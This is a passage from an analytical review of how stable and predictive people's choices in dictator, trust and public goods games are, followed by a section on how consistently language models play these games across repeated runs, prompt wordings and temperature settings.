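The correlations are somewhat higher over shorter intervals. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites six-week correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 from *Economic Games: A Performance-Based Assessment of Fairness and Altruism* (Baumert, Schlösser and Schmitt, 2014). The 2014 study measured dictators' offers, refusals in the ultimatum game, and, in a three-person game, paying to punish an unfair player and paying to compensate the victim. Only the offers and the compensation are forms of giving, so the range may not describe generosity alone.

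Baumert and colleagues conclude from these values that the games are good measures of lasting dispositions, while Binder and colleagues conclude that they are too unreliable for diagnosing individuals. Both can be right, because a correlation of 0.60 is high enough to study whether generous people differ from others on average but too low to label individuals reliably. With that correlation, about 3 in 10 of those who gave more than the median the first time would give less than the median six weeks later.

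### When average giving falls

These correlations don't measure changes in average generosity. The largest such change appears in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017). German students played the same games in three waves, four weeks apart, and 35 of them took part every time. They had new recipients in each wave and never learned what anyone else did, and the experimenters could not link decisions to names.

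In four of the games, each player started with 500 cents in laboratory money (about €3.33), and the dictator could take any amount of the other player's money. For each cent taken, the dictator gained between half a cent and two cents, depending on the game. Dictators took 302 cents on average in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third. In four other games, dictators could only give, and giving would have left them with less than the recipient. Hardly anyone gave anything in these games in any wave.

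The students' choices were fairly stable in absolute terms, mostly because so many students were selfish every time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, where they replied to another player's move, between 54% and 63% defected in all three waves, depending on the game and the move. At most 9% cooperated in all three, and between 20% and 29% cooperated in the first wave and defected in the last.

Brosig-Koch and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that students felt less pressure to please the experimenter. A newcomer who is given money and a chance to share it may guess that the experiment is about altruism and behave accordingly. After a session or two, the student has learned that nobody rewards generosity or objects to selfishness. Some other experiments fit this account. In one, dictators gave more when a sentence in the instructions reminded them that the recipient depended on them, and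 the reminder had a larger effect when a professor ran the session than when an assistant did. In another, dictators became more selfish in a second game if they had learned only a stranger's birthday between games, but not if they had learned how another participant had divided the money, perhaps because they took that division as a clue to what was expected of them.

The other explanation is moral self-licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to be selfish afterwards. An experiment with 16 dictator games in one session found both this pattern and its opposite, moral cleansing, in which people make up for earlier selfishness. If both were at work, students who took a lot in the second wave should have been inclined to take less in the third. Only 7 of the 35 ever took less in one wave than in the one before, so fading pressure seems the better explanation for such a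 steady fall in generosity. The experiment with these students did not test either explanation directly.

Few other studies show a fall this steep. A review of 129 papers on the dictator game found that gifts shrink and equal splits become rarer with repetition, and economics students who played twice, seven months apart, gave much less the second time. In Paraguay, the average anonymous gift dropped from about 5,100 guaraníes out of 14,000 in 2007 to 2,500 in 2009, but only two of the fifteen villages took part again. Average contributions to one-shot public goods games, however, have stayed about the same when people returned. In the American panel, the slider angle fell by only about half a degree a year, compared with a standard deviation between people of 14 degrees. Aging is an unlikely cause, because older participants were slightly more generous than younger ones.

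If everyone reduces their giving by the same amount and nobody reaches zero, their rank order stays the same. Once people reach zero, the correlation starts to drop even if no one overtakes anyone else. Suppose five players give $5, $4, $3, $0 and $0. If each gives $3 less the next time, stopping at zero, the gifts are $2, $1, $0, $0 and $0, and the correlation is 0.83. With a $4 reduction the correlation is 0.63, and with a $5 reduction everyone gives nothing, so it cannot be calculated.

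The German students came close to that last case. In the third wave, every student took at least 450 of the 500 cents on average. Given the overall average of 496, the standard deviation between students cannot have been more than about 13 cents, so their order in that wave carries little information. The review's figures for 40 German students, which seem to come from an early version of the same experiment, range from −0.15 to 0.56. Some of this spread is probably due to the shrinking differences between students.

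### How much one person varies within three weeks

The ten sessions of the trust-game experiment by Safra and colleagues were only two days apart, so they show how much people vary when they have had little time to change. The study's reliability of 0.11 for a single rating is probably too low, because the printed formula uses π² for the random variation in a rating, while the standard value for this kind of statistical model is π²/3. If the team used the formula as printed, the standard value would raise the reliability of a single rating to 0.27 and that of the average of one day's 16 ratings from 0.66 to about 0.86.

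Even with the higher figure, most of the variation is within people. People's daily averages had a standard deviation of 1.35 points on the nine-point scale. From this we estimate that a person's single ratings of equally promising partners typically differed from that person's own average by about two points, more than people's long-run averages differed from one another. An average of 16 ratings would differ from the person's long-run average by only about half a point if the day had no effect.

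The day probably made some difference. Safra and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by how their willingness to play changed over the three weeks. It fell slowly in 96 people, rose in 50 and fell steeply in 7, and one person was unwilling to play throughout. People who had said in a questionnaire that others can be trusted were more likely to be in the group whose willingness rose. However, a model with four groups fitted the data hardly better than one with a single group, so the groups may just be parts of a smooth range. Some of the variation may also come from people who didn't care much about their answers, because their partners were computer programs and a token was worth 10 pence.

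### Why the results differ so much

The correlation between two sessions depends only partly on the time between them. The American dictator gifts correlated equally after two and four years. Slider scores from the first session correlated at 0.79 with those a week later, 0.67 after half a year, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Half of the four-year shortfall from a perfect correlation was already present after a week, when few people can have changed much. Scores from the fifth and sixth sessions, which were also two years apart, correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the two years after the first session. People may answer more consistently once they know the task, or those who stay in a panel for four years may be unusually consistent.

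The number of decisions matters more. Over two years, single slider decisions correlated at between 0.26 and 0.57, while the score from all six correlated at 0.64. The dictator game's correlation of 0.45 is in the middle of the range for single slider decisions, so the slider score seems to be more consistent mainly because it averages six decisions. A 14-item survey about everyday kindness, such as giving food or money to a homeless person, was more consistent still, with correlations of 0.70 after two years and 0.71 after four.

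Research on risk-taking shows a similar gap between surveys and behaviour. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. People's reports of their own risk-taking were more stable than their behaviour in tasks, although the size of the gap depended on age and the kind of risk. There is no comparably large body of data on generosity.

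High stakes don't seem to make people more consistent. The Paraguayan villagers divided about a day's wages per game and showed no consistency over two years, while the Americans played for small sums and were fairly consistent. Confusion is a more plausible reason for the Paraguayan result. The villagers had a median of five years of schooling. In a separate question about risk, 19% of them in 2007 and 27% in 2009 preferred a sure 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, which could not pay less, even after a second explanation. If many people also misunderstood the dictator games, their gifts would be partly random.

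Life events have had little effect on giving. In Paraguay, changes in income and thefts made no clear difference, though people gave less after illness in the household. Some studies of natural disasters found more altruism afterwards, some found less, and some found no consistent change. Castillo and Hernandez report in *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings* that the pandemic shifted smallholder farmers' risk tolerance for two years, but a shock that affects everyone alike need not change people's rank order.

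Experience in earlier games may matter more. Paraguayan senders who had doubled their money in the 2002 trust game gave almost 1,000 guaraníes more as dictators in 2007 than senders who had only got their money back. One man who had sent everything in 2002 and received nothing in return told one of the researchers five years later that he had learned his lesson. Chuang and Schechter found no such effect on gifts in everyday life, which suggests that people had learned what was normal in the games rather than becoming more or less generous in general.

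Finally, many people give either nothing or half, which makes correlations hard to interpret. In Binder and colleagues' data, 35% of dictators gave nothing, and the American slider scores cluster around two values, one typical of people who maximize their own payoff and the other of people who maximize the joint payoff. Suppose half of all players give nothing and half give $5 out of $10, and each player has a 72.5% chance of giving the same amount again and otherwise switches to the other amount. The correlation is then 0.45, the same as in the American panel. It could also be 0.45 in a group where almost everybody changes their gift by a dollar or two.

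## Whether play in games predicts helping outside them

A generous player is only slightly more likely than a stingy one to donate, volunteer or help a stranger outside the laboratory. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) pooled earlier studies that had observed the same people in a game and in real life. The average correlation between game play and real-life behaviour was 0.14, and only 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant, according to a summary in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). This means that play accounts for about 2% of the variance in the behaviour. If generosity in the game and helpfulness outside it both followed a bell curve, the more generous of two players would also be more helpful about 54% of the time.

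Even 0.14 may be too high, because researchers who find no link are less likely to publish. The papers that reported significant correlations had an average of 0.27, as Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) note in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*

### Five requests outside a laboratory

Most earlier studies compared one game with one behaviour. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a London experiment that compared several of each. The 363 participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week in 2012. On the first day, they rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to a charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games with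 stakes of £10. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30, including plenty of coins, and left one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things.

| Request | People | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two large but light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% helped |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% lent it |
| Give to a charity for children in developing countries | 59 | 58% gave, up to £5 |
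| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% gave, up to £2.10 |
| Give to the laboratory's own research | 48 | 50% gave, up to £2 |

The researchers correlated each of the eight game decisions with each of the five responses and with all three kinds of donation combined, which makes 48 correlations. Only one was significant. Trust-game senders who passed on more also gave more to the children's charity (a correlation of 0.54). Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests.

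Any single one of these tests could easily have missed a real link. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left little variation to predict, and with 50 people a true correlation of 0.14 reaches significance only about one time in six. But if all 48 true correlations were 0.14, about eight of the tests should have been significant, and only one was. This suggests that the links are weaker overall, but doesn't establish it, because the tests share the same people and decisions. The combined donations are more informative because they come from 180 people, enough for any correlation above about 0.15 to be significant. Their correlation with dictator gifts was not significant.

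Two thirds of the correlations between players' decisions in different games were significant, and some were above 0.4, so the players were not deciding at random. Their decisions correlated weakly with the good deeds they had reported on the first day, with no correlation above 0.2.

### Which behaviour should a game predict?

If a game fails to predict whether people carry boxes, researchers can say that it was never meant to. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* that this defence is always available, and that when a game does predict some behaviour, researchers can find an analogy afterwards. To find out what researchers expect the games to predict, they reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used these games without any data from real life. Of the 52, 34 named a real-life setting to which the results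 might apply. Among the 18 that named one for the dictator game, 39% mentioned political and social issues, 33% social and household interactions (friends splitting a restaurant bill, for example) and 28% charity. No paper mentioned charity for a trust or ultimatum game. By this standard, the London donations were a fair test of the dictator game but a less obvious test of the others.

A game can be made to resemble a particular behaviour more closely. In their donation experiments, Wang and Navarro-Martinez had students play different versions of the dictator game. The researchers started from the usual anonymous game between students and added a recipient in real need, then money that the player had earned, then a face-to-face encounter. A few days later, just after the students had received €15 in small notes and coins, a woman with a charity bucket asked them for a donation in a campus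 square. Some weeks after that, they got an email with a link to information about volunteering.

The correlation between the game and the street donation rose sharply as the researchers added these features, but the correlation with interest in volunteering did not. If the features had made the game a better measure of generosity in general, both correlations should have risen. It seems more likely that the game and the donation came to depend on the same particular things, such as how hard someone finds it to refuse a person standing in front of them. However, the volunteering result is weak evidence, because clicking on a link takes almost no effort and may be a poor measure of generosity.

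### Averaging many acts and many rounds

Measurement error may also explain the London result. Whether someone gives to a collector on a particular afternoon depends on their mood, how rushed they are and their opinion of the charity, and a single decision in a game is noisy too. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had the same people play three games on seven occasions. They also tracked these people's everyday helping for 14 days with the day reconstruction method, in which people go back over a day episode by episode. The games correlated only weakly with single helpful acts, but they predicted helping much better as the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds. Statistical methods that allow for measurement error improved the prediction further.

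The reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula also tells us how much improvement to expect. If k measurements correlate with one another at r, using their average instead of a single one multiplies the correlation with anything else by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With k = 8, this is 1.55 when r is 0.33 but only 1.13 when r is 0.75, because measurements that correlate strongly have little noise to average out.

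Haesevoets and colleagues had 178 Belgian psychology students play eight versions each of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which players take from a shared pool and whatever they leave is multiplied and divided equally. The students also completed twelve measures of helpful behaviour. Some were close to real decisions, such as leaving a name and address to register as a blood donor, while others asked about past donations, environmental habits or activism. The table shows the average correlations.

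| Game | One version, one behaviour | Eight versions, one behaviour | One version, all twelve behaviours | Eight versions, all twelve behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The versions of the prisoner's dilemma correlated with one another at about 0.33, and the twelve behaviours at about 0.25. From a starting correlation of 0.11, the formula predicts 0.17, 0.20 and 0.30 for the other three columns, very close to the correlations in the students' answers. So the weak correlations with single acts come partly from noise, and averaging removes about as much of it as the formula predicts.

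Correcting the figures in the last column for the remaining error raises them only to 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.32 for the public goods game, so even perfect measurements would have only 10% to 12% of their variance in common. The commons dilemma score hardly predicted anything, even though it was already very reliable. The measures of helping were also all self-reports or stated intentions, which the students gave in the same session as the games, so a student who wanted to look good could have done so in both.

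Averaging also strengthens the link with personality. *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022) reviews a study in which choices in five different games correlated with one another at 0.31 on average. The average correlation between these choices and traits related to concern for others was 0.14 for a single game and 0.21 for all five combined, as the formula predicts.

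### What players and their friends report

Binder and colleagues used a questionnaire designed to describe the same kinds of behaviour as the games. On its help-giving scale, people report how readily they share money, time or information with others who need or deserve it. Across several studies, help-giving correlated at 0.27 with the amount shared in a dictator game. The team also reports that each additional standard deviation of help-giving multiplied the odds of sharing anything by five. The correlation is the better guide, because the effect on the odds seems too large. An effect of that size would explain more than a third of the variance, but the team estimates that all the predictors together explain 9%.

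The punishment scale predicted behavior much less well. It predicted the smallest offer that people said they would accept in an ultimatum game, but not whether they rejected an unfair offer, or whether and how much they paid to punish free-riders in a public goods game. This makes the 0.27 figure more convincing as evidence about generosity specifically, since a general habit of giving flattering answers would not obviously affect only one scale. But people who like to appear generous could still exaggerate their helpfulness and also give more when an experimenter is watching.

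Friends and relatives have less reason to exaggerate a person's generosity than the person does. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) recruited 276 people in Miami, mostly students, who made six decisions each as dictator, trust-game sender and trust-game receiver, with endowments between 30 cents and $1. The participants then answered questionnaires about their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and could donate some of their winnings to three charities after watching a short video about each. At least a week later, 200 came back and repeated the games and donations. The researchers then asked people the participants had named to fill in the same questionnaires about them. On average, about two people per participant did so, but 55 participants had none.

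The six rounds of each task made it possible to separate general from game-specific variation, which the 2014 study could not do because people made each decision only once. A single factor fitted the 18 decisions badly. Three factors, one for each task, fitted well and correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.63. McAuliffe and colleagues then rewrote this as a bifactor model, which splits the decisions as follows (each part has its own loading):

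return = general + error

dictator gift = general + dictator-specific + error

sender's transfer = general + sender-specific + error

The general factor is therefore whatever the returns consistently measure, and the specific factors are whatever else the other two tasks measure. The researchers chose the returns for this role because reciprocity, equity and equality are all reasons to give something back. This choice is a matter of judgement, since the model would fit equally well with another task in that role.

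| Trait | Who reported it | Correlation with general factor, first session | Correlation with general factor, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | the player | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism | friends and relatives | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust | the player | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust | friends and relatives | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | the player | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness | friends and relatives | 0.33 | 0.24 |

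In the first session, every correlation except the one of 0.14 was significant. In the second, only the correlation of 0.24 was, and it fell to 0.08 when the researchers let the specific factors predict trustworthiness as well. The loss of significance overstates the change between sessions, because fewer people took part in the second and the correlation with friend-rated altruism barely changed. But the average of the six correlations still fell from 0.21 to about 0.12, and the drop for self-reported trust was too large for the smaller sample to explain.

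The exact values also depend on the model. The general factor correlated at 0.33 with friends' reports of trustworthiness and 0.14 with players' reports, while the returns on their own correlated at 0.21 and 0.02. If the general factor is the error-free part of the returns, the two should predict the reports about equally well.

In the second session, players gave less as dictators and donated less to the charities. In the trust game they sent as much as before but returned less. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people first play by the habits of everyday life and then learn that selfishness has no bad consequences in the laboratory. The same may have happened to the German students who took more from wave to wave. An unusual mood on the first day could explain why play matched the questionnaires that players filled in that day, but not why it matched what friends reported after the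 second session.

Scores on the games and donations correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 between the two sessions, so the players' rank order changed only moderately, while its link with life outside the games weakened. People can evidently play consistently without being as consistent in how they treat others elsewhere, and a high retest correlation doesn't show which of these behaviors a game has measured.

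### How much of the shared variation is generosity?

Suppose that what different games have in common consists of two unrelated parts, generosity that also shows outside the laboratory and a way of behaving in experiments. Suppose this generosity makes up a share g of the variance in what the games have in common, and a share h of the variance in an error-free measure of helping outside the laboratory. The correlation between what the games have in common and the outside measure is then √(g × h). If generosity makes up the same share of both, g equals the correlation. If the outside measure reflects only generosity, g equals the correlation squared.

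For the Belgian students, the corrected correlations of 0.32 and 0.35 imply that generosity accounts for about a third of the shared variation on the first assumption and about a tenth on the second. In Miami, the correlations with friends' reports average 0.23 for the first session, which gives 23% or 5%, and 0.14 for the second, which gives 14% or 2%. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, because friends see only part of what a person does and questionnaires have biases. The share could be higher than a third if the outside measures capture generosity less well than the games do, which is possible given that they include behaviours such as commuting by train. A reasonable guess is about a quarter for people who are new to the games and less for those who have played before.

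Some of the remaining three quarters may be real generosity of a narrow kind, towards anonymous strangers and with money that the player did nothing to earn. But the situation clearly matters too. In Miami, the games correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with donations made in the same cubicle, from the same winnings, when the experimenters asked for them. In London, dictator gifts had no significant correlation with donations to a collector outside the door. The unpaid help in the 2014 study is more like the Miami donations, because the experimenters also asked for it themselves.

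## Asking a language model the same question many times and in many wordings

Many language models give almost the same amount every time they get the same dictator-game prompt, but some give a very different amount when a few words of the prompt change. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a model's giving is stable.

In the basic experiment, a researcher tells a model, for example, that it has $10 and must decide how much to give to another participant. The researcher records the gift, then sends the same prompt again in a new conversation. 100 runs might produce 97 gifts of $5 and three of $10, and these counts estimate the probabilities from which the software draws the answers. Even if all 100 gifts are $5, the model could give some other amount up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. After 10 identical gifts, the limit is 26%.

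### Eight models and ten wordings

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, ran this experiment on one model each from DeepSeek, Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT), Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Mistral (Mixtral). They wrote ten wordings of the dictator game, all meant to be neutral, and ran each ten times at temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They changed one thing at a time from a standard condition, which had a sum of $10 and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

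| What changed | The eight variants | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | none, three very short ones, and long ones from DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products | The short ones made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made four models more generous and Grok's made three more generous. Claude's had no clear effect. |
| Amount | small and large whole numbers, special numbers, and numbers with 10 or 20 decimal places | Gemini gave away a larger share of larger sums. |
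| Unit | various currencies, different names for the same currency, litres of water, kilograms of rice | Gemini gave more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". |

Most models usually split the money evenly, whatever the condition. This may reflect a preference or just a default answer. When models split the money unevenly, they mostly gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen was the most likely to keep more than half.

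DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from an even split, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini's gifts changed a lot with small edits to the prompt. It also gave a larger share when more money was at stake, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Einwiller and colleagues describe DeepSeek as stable in all conditions, but list it among the four models that became more generous under DeepSeek's long system prompt. DeepSeek therefore seems stable mainly when the wording, amount or unit changes.

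Each model also answered freely, then read its own answer and reported how much the dictator had kept and given. If a model sometimes confused the two amounts, a gift of $2 would be recorded as $8, but an even split would stay the same. This mistake would therefore make only the models that depart from an even split look more erratic. Using one judge for all eight models, or checking a sample by hand, would have shown how often this happened. The models were also already dated when the study appeared in November 2025 (the Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku), so the ranking is weak evidence about the same companies' current products.

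### How much of the spread comes from the wording?

The study's plots pool the answers to all ten wordings, so a wide spread could come from the wording, from sampling or from both. Here are two invented models that each play four wordings of a $10 dictator game four times. Both give the same 16 amounts, but divided differently among the wordings.

| | Model P: gifts | Average | Model Q: gifts | Average |
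|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | $5, $5, $5, $5 | $5.00 | $5, $1, $8, $5 | $4.75 |
| Wording 2 | $5, $5, $5, $5 | $5.00 | $8, $5, $5, $2 | $5.00 |
| Wording 3 | $2, $1, $2, $3 | $2.00 | $5, $2, $5, $8 | $5.00 |
| Wording 4 | $8, $8, $8, $8 | $8.00 | $3, $5, $8, $5 | $5.25 |

We find the variance due to sampling by calculating the variance of the four runs within each wording and averaging across wordings. It is 0.17 squared dollars for P and 6.13 for Q.

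The part due to wording comes from the variance of the four averages, which is 6.00 for P and 0.04 for Q. But averages of four runs would differ a little even if the wording had no effect, so we subtract the sampling part divided by the number of runs:

wording part = variance of the averages − sampling part / runs per wording

For P this is 6.00 − 0.17/4 = 5.96, so wording accounts for 97% of the total. For Q it is 0.04 − 6.13/4, which is negative, so we count it as zero. A researcher who tried only the first wording on P would see $5 four times and might call the model perfectly consistent, although its average gift ranges from $2 to $8 across wordings.

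*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how robust models are to changes in the prompt, splits the variance in benchmark scores in a similar way. If a study doesn't estimate the variance between runs separately, its estimate of the variance from wording includes it and is only an upper bound. The estimate is also imprecise when a study uses few wordings. Even with ten, the true standard deviation between wordings could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, assuming that the averages for each wording follow a bell curve.

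The calculation also assumes that every wording is a version of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the task, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the answers of four models in about half of the behavioural games.

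### What temperature zero hides

When the temperature is set to zero, the software picks the most probable answer every time. A hundred runs then give no more information than one, apart from small technical variations, so this setting doesn't solve the sampling problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments, 3 of which used it.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate or hide the effect of wording. Suppose a model gives "$5" with probability 0.51 and "$3" with probability 0.49, and a new wording swaps the two probabilities. At temperature 1 the average gift falls from $4.02 to $3.98, but at temperature zero the gift falls from $5 to $3. Now suppose the new wording instead lowers the probability of "$5" from 0.95 to 0.55, with "$3" still the only other answer. At temperature 1 the average gift falls from $4.90 to $4.10, but at temperature zero the gift stays at $5.

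Some companies let researchers see the probabilities of a model's possible answers, which makes repeated runs unnecessary when the model answers without reasoning first. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses these probabilities to study seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The models decided how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a shared fund, and the prompt included a suggested number. The team tested four versions of the sentence introducing that number, for example describing it as a pre-selected value or as what "the system suggests". The same model could put a high probability on the suggested number with one version and almost none with another. Sampling noise can't explain this because the team didn't sample. However, some versions recommended the number more strongly than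 others, so some of the change may be a sensible response.

### Newer models

The clearest real example of a model like P comes from matching pennies, a game without a generous option. Two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, presented this game to six recent models in 12 ways, changing the letters that named the options and their order. Three of the models were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), and the other three have downloadable weights.

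In one version of the game, the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option. When the models reasoned before answering, Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in all 1,440 runs, and the commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Each prompt nearly always led to the same answer, but the overall results looked random, with a split close to 50–50, because each option came first in half of the prompts.

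The order mattered much less when the payoffs favoured one option. When the six models played the role that could win a prize eight times the basic one, they went for it in 95% to 99.7% of runs. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that when 12 models chose between investments, changes in presentation altered how strongly the models preferred one to another but rarely changed which one they preferred, unless the two were nearly tied. Perhaps the models that always split $10 evenly strongly prefer that split, while Gemini in the dictator experiment was nearly indifferent between its options.

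*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested barely changed how much they contributed when the game was reworded. Six copies of a model each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended up below 120, all six risked losing whatever they had kept. The table shows the average total contribution per copy, over 20 games in each condition.

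| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Same prompt again | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 35.6 |
| First rewording | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Second rewording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Temperature zero | 21.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 35.1 |

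Grok's average changed by 0.5 units when the team repeated the original prompt, but it fell by 14.5 with the second rewording. The other four models changed by at most one unit. Although Qwen's average was stable, how often it contributed nothing in the last round varied widely between prompts, and that last contribution often decided whether the group reached its target.

Huynh and colleagues also tested a prompt with an added sentence saying that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. Compared with an otherwise identical prompt, Qwen's average contribution dropped from 18.7 to 8.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 19.4 to 13.9. But the added sentence gives the models a goal, so the drop is not evidence that they are sensitive to neutral rewording.

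Older models have shown similar stability in some games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a Llama model playing a public goods game contributed an average of 18.71 out of 20 with the original prompt and 18.79 when the prompt described a community project. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed moderately more with the new prompt. The experiment ran the new prompt only once, so chance could explain part of o1-mini's increase.

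*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) reports the least favourable result for consistency. The team used 40 versions of each of seven games, most of them written by ChatGPT, with the same payoffs but different stories. In the dictator game, the money was a surprise bonus in one version and left over from a project in another. For each of four older models, the team fitted a line that predicts the gift from the endowment in some versions, then compared its predictions for another version with those of a line fitted directly to that version. The difference is 0 if the two lines agree and 1 if they disagree completely. It averaged 0.525 for the dictator and trust games, the highest of the seven, and 0.052 for a choice between lotteries.

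These numbers probably overstate the effect of wording. The measure sorts the predicted gifts into 20 bands and counts a disagreement whenever the two lines put a gift in different bands. Endowments ranged from $250 to $2,000, so if a model gave about half, each band would be about $44 wide, and shifting every prediction by $23 would produce a score of about 0.525. Across all seven games, using a line from other versions increased the prediction error by only about 1% when the models reasoned first and 3% when they didn't. Knowing the version explained an extra 3% of the variance in choices with reasoning and 8% without it. Some of the stories may also reasonably affect gifts, since people too might feel more entitled to keep a bonus than leftover project money.

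### Larger sums, other units and new instructions

Changing the amount in a prompt isn't always neutral, because $10 and $10,000 are different stakes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, between 0.01 and 1,000, which in theory should make no difference. But it changed how often five commercial models cooperated, sometimes by a lot and often in opposite directions, so averaging over the models would hide much of the effect. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation, and a model might reasonably give less weight to a penalty of 0.06 than to one of 6,000.

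The models' responses to instructions are harder to explain. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". Claude and Gemini did the opposite when the penalties were larger. Confusing prompts may partly explain this, because the Arabic and Chinese versions described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximize a reward.

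*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that separates the effect of the stake from random variation between samples. A model makes 100 ultimatum offers at each of several stakes between 2 and 10, and the researchers measure how consistent its offers are within each stake and between stakes. But offers must be whole numbers, so a model whose rule is to offer half can offer only 1 or 2 when the stake is 3. The share it offers would therefore vary between stakes even though its rule stays the same.

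System prompt instructions can have large effects when they are about generosity itself. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, used system prompts to make six models greedy, fair or selfless before they bargained over $10. The models almost always chose a strategy that matched the instruction, but the greedy and selfless ones ended up with less extreme splits than the team expected from people of those types. The prompt template made no significant difference, but with only ten games per combination, the study could easily have missed small effects.

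A prompt can also change whose preference the model reports. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compares asking models to choose as a participant with asking them to predict what a participant would prefer. The predicted choices were more generous on average, though not for every model. These are different questions, so the gap between the answers shouldn't count as inconsistency.

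### Rerunning a model and retesting a person

When researchers retest people after four months or four years, the participants have grown older, had new experiences and perhaps learned something from the first session. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same between runs, and a new conversation contains no trace of earlier ones. As long as the company doesn't change the model, a run next year draws from the same probabilities as a run today. Asking a model the same question a hundred times is therefore like making a hundred copies of a person at one moment and asking each copy once. The copies might agree almost perfectly, but this wouldn't tell us whether the person will be as generous in four years.

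The correlation of 0.45 between Americans' gifts in dictator games four years apart is not comparable with a model's agreement across runs. The correlation reflects differences between people and four years of change in them, whereas repeated runs test one unchanged set of weights. To learn whether a product stays generous over time, researchers have to test successive versions, which have different weights.

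Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires repeatedly to models and to people. The models' scores varied more than people's between repetitions and between wordings, and the researchers concluded that models lack the long-term stability of human personality. The results don't support that conclusion about long-term stability if the weights were the same each time, because the variation between repetitions would come from sampling rather than from change over time. People's scores may also have varied less because they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

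Rerunning a model on the same prompt leaves out much of what varies in a person's life from day to day, such as mood, company and recent events. The closest equivalent for a model is probably the text around the question, because users rarely send exactly the same prompt twice. Variation across wordings is therefore a better guide to a model's consistency in use than variation across runs.

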